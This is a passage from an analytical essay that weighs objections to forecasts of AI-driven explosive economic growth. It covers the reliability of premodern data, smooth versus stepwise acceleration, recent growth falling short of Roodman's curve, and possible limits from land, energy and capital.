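The research law also treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this assumption for AI research. The assumption would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing. On this view, buying more AI workers can't make up for research tasks that none of them can do.

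### Automating research before the rest of the economy

The review's condition is easiest to meet when AI can do nearly all work. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to economies where AI automates some sectors before others. Progress in one field of research can make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research in every field. Growth becomes hyperbolic if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas.

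Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI fully automates software research but only 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. If they are right, the feedback loop could restart long before AI replaces most workers. But the simulation is simple and calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, so the six-year result depends on those trends continuing and on returns to research, which are still hard to measure.

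## Objections to extending the historical trend, and the review's answers

Roodman's forecast fails if the long acceleration in growth never happened or has ended. The review's argument relies less on history, so an objection to the historical trend can seriously weaken the forecast while affecting the review much less.

### Is the old data good enough?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined the sources behind estimates of premodern growth and found very little support for the claim that growth rates rose with the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but sees almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well.

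Some of the historical data is very thinly sourced. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The main datasets also share sources. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas of world population by McEvedy and Jones for all his estimates before 1500, and De Long built his output series on population estimates. So the similar values of B that Roodman found in his own series and De Long's are weaker confirmation than they would be if the two series were independent.

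Roodman's earliest GWP figures are in effect population estimates, so a good fit to those millennia shows at most that population growth accelerated. Population is a fair stand-in for technology if better technology always led to more people instead of higher incomes. But that assumption is part of the theory, and since the early figures are based on it, they can't be used to test it.

Garfinkel ran a regression on population data up to 1700 to estimate how strongly the growth rate rose with population. The exponent was between about −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means exponential growth. The premodern data therefore don't establish any acceleration, though they are consistent with a fairly strong one. Including later data doesn't resolve this, because the same regression would give a positive exponent even if population had been flat until 1700 and had then grown by a steady 2% a year.

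Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent equals 1, the value Kremer found, even though any value above zero implies infinite output in finite time. He also argued that fitting a smooth curve to a history of jumps would leave a pattern in the errors that a proper statistical model can detect. Both points are right, but the second also counts against Roodman's own model, because the errors of his preferred fit show such a pattern.

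The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual acceleration in the comments on Garfinkel's post, but agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between year 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Nobody believes it grew that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for year 1 is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same method gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is much more plausible. An error of about a factor of two in the estimate for year 1 could therefore remove most of the apparent acceleration.

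Christiano didn't conclude that growth came in jumps. Discarding bad data leaves people with their earlier beliefs. In this case it also removes some of the evidence against smooth acceleration, since measured growth in the first millennium was well below Roodman's curve.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also cites evidence that doesn't depend on growth rates. Kremer compared five regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as expected if larger populations produce more ideas. The probability of an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But the match has other possible explanations. For example, Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

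Erdil and Besiroglu grant that there is "reasonable debate" about both the fit and the reliability of the data, but say that the theory arguably captures the key dynamics. This mostly concedes the objection. If the data can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, a match with the data is weak evidence for the theory. The review doesn't discuss Garfinkel's findings.

The objection greatly weakens Roodman's appeal to "12,000 years". It weakens the review less, because the review's theory also has to explain the better-documented rise in growth after 1500 and the end of that rise in the twentieth century. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the whole record but generous for the years before 1500.

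### One process or several jumps?

The economist Robin Hanson described the same history differently. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) models world output since two million BCE as a combination of three modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grows exponentially at its own rate. A new, faster mode starts too small to affect the total but eventually dominates it.

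This is hard to distinguish from hyperbolic growth. Suppose, for example, that an old sector makes up 99% of the economy and grows by 0.1% a year, while a new sector makes up 1% and grows by 3%.

| Years elapsed | New sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 75% | 2.3% |
| 300 | 98% | 2.9% |

Growth accelerates for three centuries as the economy gets larger, although neither sector's growth ever speeds up, and then levels off just below 3%. Someone who fitted a hyperbolic curve in year 200 would wrongly predict an explosion. Davidson similarly notes that actual growth seems to have risen throughout 1500 to 1900, but that a single gradual shift to a higher growth rate would look the same.

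Christiano objects that three exponentials need more parameters than one hyperbolic curve and still fit the post-1500 data very badly. Garfinkel answers that there is no reason to expect a worldwide transition to follow a neat sum of exponentials, especially when potatoes and maize from the Americas were also raising populations elsewhere. His best guess, if growth wasn't hyperbolic, is that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough ceiling on how fast economies could grow.

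They also disagree about what could have caused a jump. Garfinkel lists seven ways in which premodern economies differed from modern ones, including their energy sources, slow transport, lack of education and almost complete lack of organised research. Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because something has to make all seven change together. Garfinkel cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account as an example of how they might be linked. Expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages combined with cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through invention. Christiano responds that the boom before the tipping point is already most of the acceleration he wants to forecast.

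The evidence doesn't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, though Roodman has moved some way towards the second view. He wrote that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic" and that he would put significant weight on the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. He added that he had seen no compact theory of such episodes, meaning equations in which the present state of the economy determines when the next one comes.

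If growth rose in jumps in the past, it could jump again. Hanson extrapolated from the few past jumps to a new mode in which the economy doubles in days or weeks, and considered very large changes likely within a century. Davidson notes that anyone who uses the step view to rule out explosive growth has to explain why steps happened before but won't happen again. So the step view undermines the 2047 date without showing that growth will stay near 3%. It also weakens the case for the review's mechanism, because if the feedback between people and ideas didn't cause the Industrial Revolution, there is less historical evidence that restoring it with AI would have a comparable effect.

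Many economists think institutions matter more to growth than the number of people with ideas. Institutions here are the rules, such as property rights and limits on rulers, that decide whether people gain from investing and inventing. In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that culture and institutions matter but treated them as "corrections on top of" their theory. They argued that institutions influenced which countries industrialised first and would influence which ones first see explosive growth.

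The 2024 revision drops this passage and cites work by Douglass North and by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who treat institutions as more fundamental. As in the earlier text, Erdil and Besiroglu say it might be appropriate to put some weight on such accounts and to be less confident that adding labour will produce explosive growth, so the revision mainly removes a dismissive claim. They still list the comparison of rival theories of economic history as an open question.

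Garfinkel points out that countries' growth rates today differ enormously in ways that population doesn't explain, and that growth can surge once a country removes a bottleneck such as bad government. But this evidence is mostly about countries catching up with richer ones. The richest countries have had fairly good institutions for over a century, and their income per person has still grown by only about 2% a year. Something else must limit their growth, and a shortage of researchers is a reasonable candidate. Institutions could still block an AI boom if existing laws and markets can't cope with it, which the review discusses mainly under regulation.

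### Growth has fallen short of the curve

Roodman's equation does not account for the economy's recent growth rate, which is why it predicted growth of about 7% from 2019. Davidson reports that the model first reaches 30% growth at a median date of 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

World output has since grown much more slowly than Roodman's model projected. Measured at purchasing-power prices, as in his series, it shrank by about 3% in 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021 and has grown by a little over 3% a year since. The total rise from 2019 to 2026 is about 22%, compared with about 69% on the simplified version of Roodman's curve. The pandemic explains only a few percentage points of this gap, because most of the lost output came back in 2021.

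If the same curve starts again from the 2026 level, the explosion moves from 2047 to about 2051. Re-estimating B would probably delay it further. A date of 2051 is still well within the model's range, so the past seven years of slow growth don't refute the model on their own. But they extend a run of low results that began in 1990, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

Davidson discusses this failure of Roodman's curve, though the review doesn't. Models of this kind predict faster growth than has occurred in GWP since 1960 and in income per person in the leading countries since 1900. Davidson's explanation is that they leave out the demographic transition, which began in rich countries around 1880. Slow growth is therefore evidence against using the models now, but not against their account of earlier centuries. The review's theory makes the same distinction, and predicts that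 acceleration will resume only once AI can replace workers.

This defence could look too convenient, because theorists added falling birth rates to their models after growth had stopped accelerating. A rival explanation is that new ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson compared the two explanations in several growth models. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept responding to output, despite the diminishing returns to research that economists have observed. With the fall in birth rates, acceleration would have ended even if diminishing returns had been much milder. This favours the demographic explanation, but the models share most of the theory's assumptions, and Davidson thinks it is reasonable to remain uncertain.

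The theory makes a prediction that differs from Roodman's and doesn't involve AI. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers should grow more slowly, and so should income per person. Recent growth fits this prediction better than it fits an approaching explosion. Progress in AI hasn't visibly changed world growth so far, but the theory predicts no such change until AI can do most work. Recent growth is therefore evidence against Roodman's forecast but not against the review's main claim, though growth figures from the 2020s can't confirm that claim either.

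Davidson discusses a further version of this objection, that 30% growth is too far outside anything seen before. The reply is that growth rates of 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900 were also unprecedented at the time. The first example rests on the poor data that Garfinkel criticised, but the second is solid. A lack of precedent is a reason for a low starting probability, but it can't rule out another increase.

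### Could a new limit stop the acceleration?

Economic growth stopped accelerating when population growth stopped responding to output. Even after AI removes that limit, another could stop acceleration again. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the chance of this from history. They count one such limit while growth rates rose by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 32-fold, since the agricultural era. Explosive growth requires a rise of one more order of magnitude, from about 3% to 30%.

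They then use a version of Laplace's rule, a method for estimating how often something happens from very few cases. Here the "time" between events is the amount of acceleration, not the number of years. After one limit in 1.5 orders of magnitude, the chance of getting through the next order without another is 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 60%. The chance of meeting a new limit is therefore

$$1-\frac{1}{1+1/1.5}=40\%.$$

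The answer depends on how much past acceleration one counts.

| Acceleration counted | Growth rate at the start, if it ended at 3% | Chance of a new limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 orders of magnitude | about 0.1% | 40% |
| 2 orders of magnitude | 0.03% | 33% |
| 3 orders of magnitude | 0.003% | 25% |

In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, and it averaged 0.005% over the five millennia before that. Counting from 10,000 BCE gives nearly three orders of magnitude and a chance of about 25%. The choice of starting date depends on the least reliable figures in the record. The result also depends on the number of limits, since the same rule would give 64% if history contained two in 1.5 orders of magnitude. With only one observed case, 40% is best read as "quite possible".

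Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a lower figure, "unlikely" (10% to 33%), after looking at the most plausible limits. They estimate that incoming solar energy is about 1,000 times what people use, though elsewhere they put current use at 0.01% of incoming energy, which implies 10,000 times. Either figure leaves plenty of room for growth. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold, which the review rounds up to two orders of magnitude.

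The review argues that even if output needed land in fixed proportion, there would be enough habitable land for explosive growth as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. That limit is slightly too generous, because at 30% a year output rises 67-fold in 16 years and a hundredfold in under 18. Using all the habitable land would also mean building on every farm and forest. But the assumption of fixed proportions is pessimistic, because output per square kilometre can rise a great deal.

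Capital could limit growth if factories and power stations take too long to build. The review's calculations suggest that this would prevent explosive growth only if investment adjusts much more slowly than the economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained growth of around 10% a year and reached about 15% in single years, so 30% would be only twice China's peak. But China was catching up and could copy or import technology from other countries. An economy at the frontier would have to design much of its new equipment, although AI could help with that.

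The review's estimate is also lower because current returns to scale on labour and capital appear to be well above the 0.68 threshold, and because the switch from human to AI workers could produce a burst of very fast growth even if acceleration later stopped. The first reason carries less weight than it seems to, because acceleration weakens steeply as returns to scale fall.

Checking land, energy and capital also can't rule out a limit that nobody has thought of, which the historical estimate was meant to cover. In 1800, shortly after Thomas Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply, few people would have guessed that the next limit would be richer families choosing to have fewer children. The inside evidence should therefore move the 40% only modestly. "Unlikely" is still defensible towards the top of its range, and counting from 10,000 BCE gives a figure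 inside that range without using the evidence on land or energy. Davidson considered a wider set of bottlenecks, which also included regulation and slow physical experiments, and put the chance that one of them prevents 30% growth at below 50%, though he spent very little time on the question.

### Why electricity and computers didn't speed up growth

Electricity, cars, aircraft and computers transformed daily life, yet income per person in the United States and other rich countries kept growing by about 2% a year. If AI is another technology of this kind, its effect on growth should be similarly modest. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this reasoning for technologies in general, and would not expect even cheap nuclear fusion to cause explosive growth.

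Erdil and Besiroglu make an exception for AI that can do nearly all work, because it would let investment expand the labour force. Electricity made each worker more productive but did not create more workers. They therefore think it very unlikely that this objection holds if the others fail.

The review's answer holds for the AI it describes. It also fits the history, because if ideas get harder to find, we shouldn't expect each great invention to raise the growth rate. Electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2% when it would otherwise have fallen. But the answer gives no reason to expect explosive growth from AI that does many tasks and still needs people for the rest. Electricity remains a reasonable comparison for that kind of AI, because economies have automated work for two centuries without explosive growth, and Davidson argues that AI would have to automate a much wider range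 of tasks, much faster, to produce a different result.
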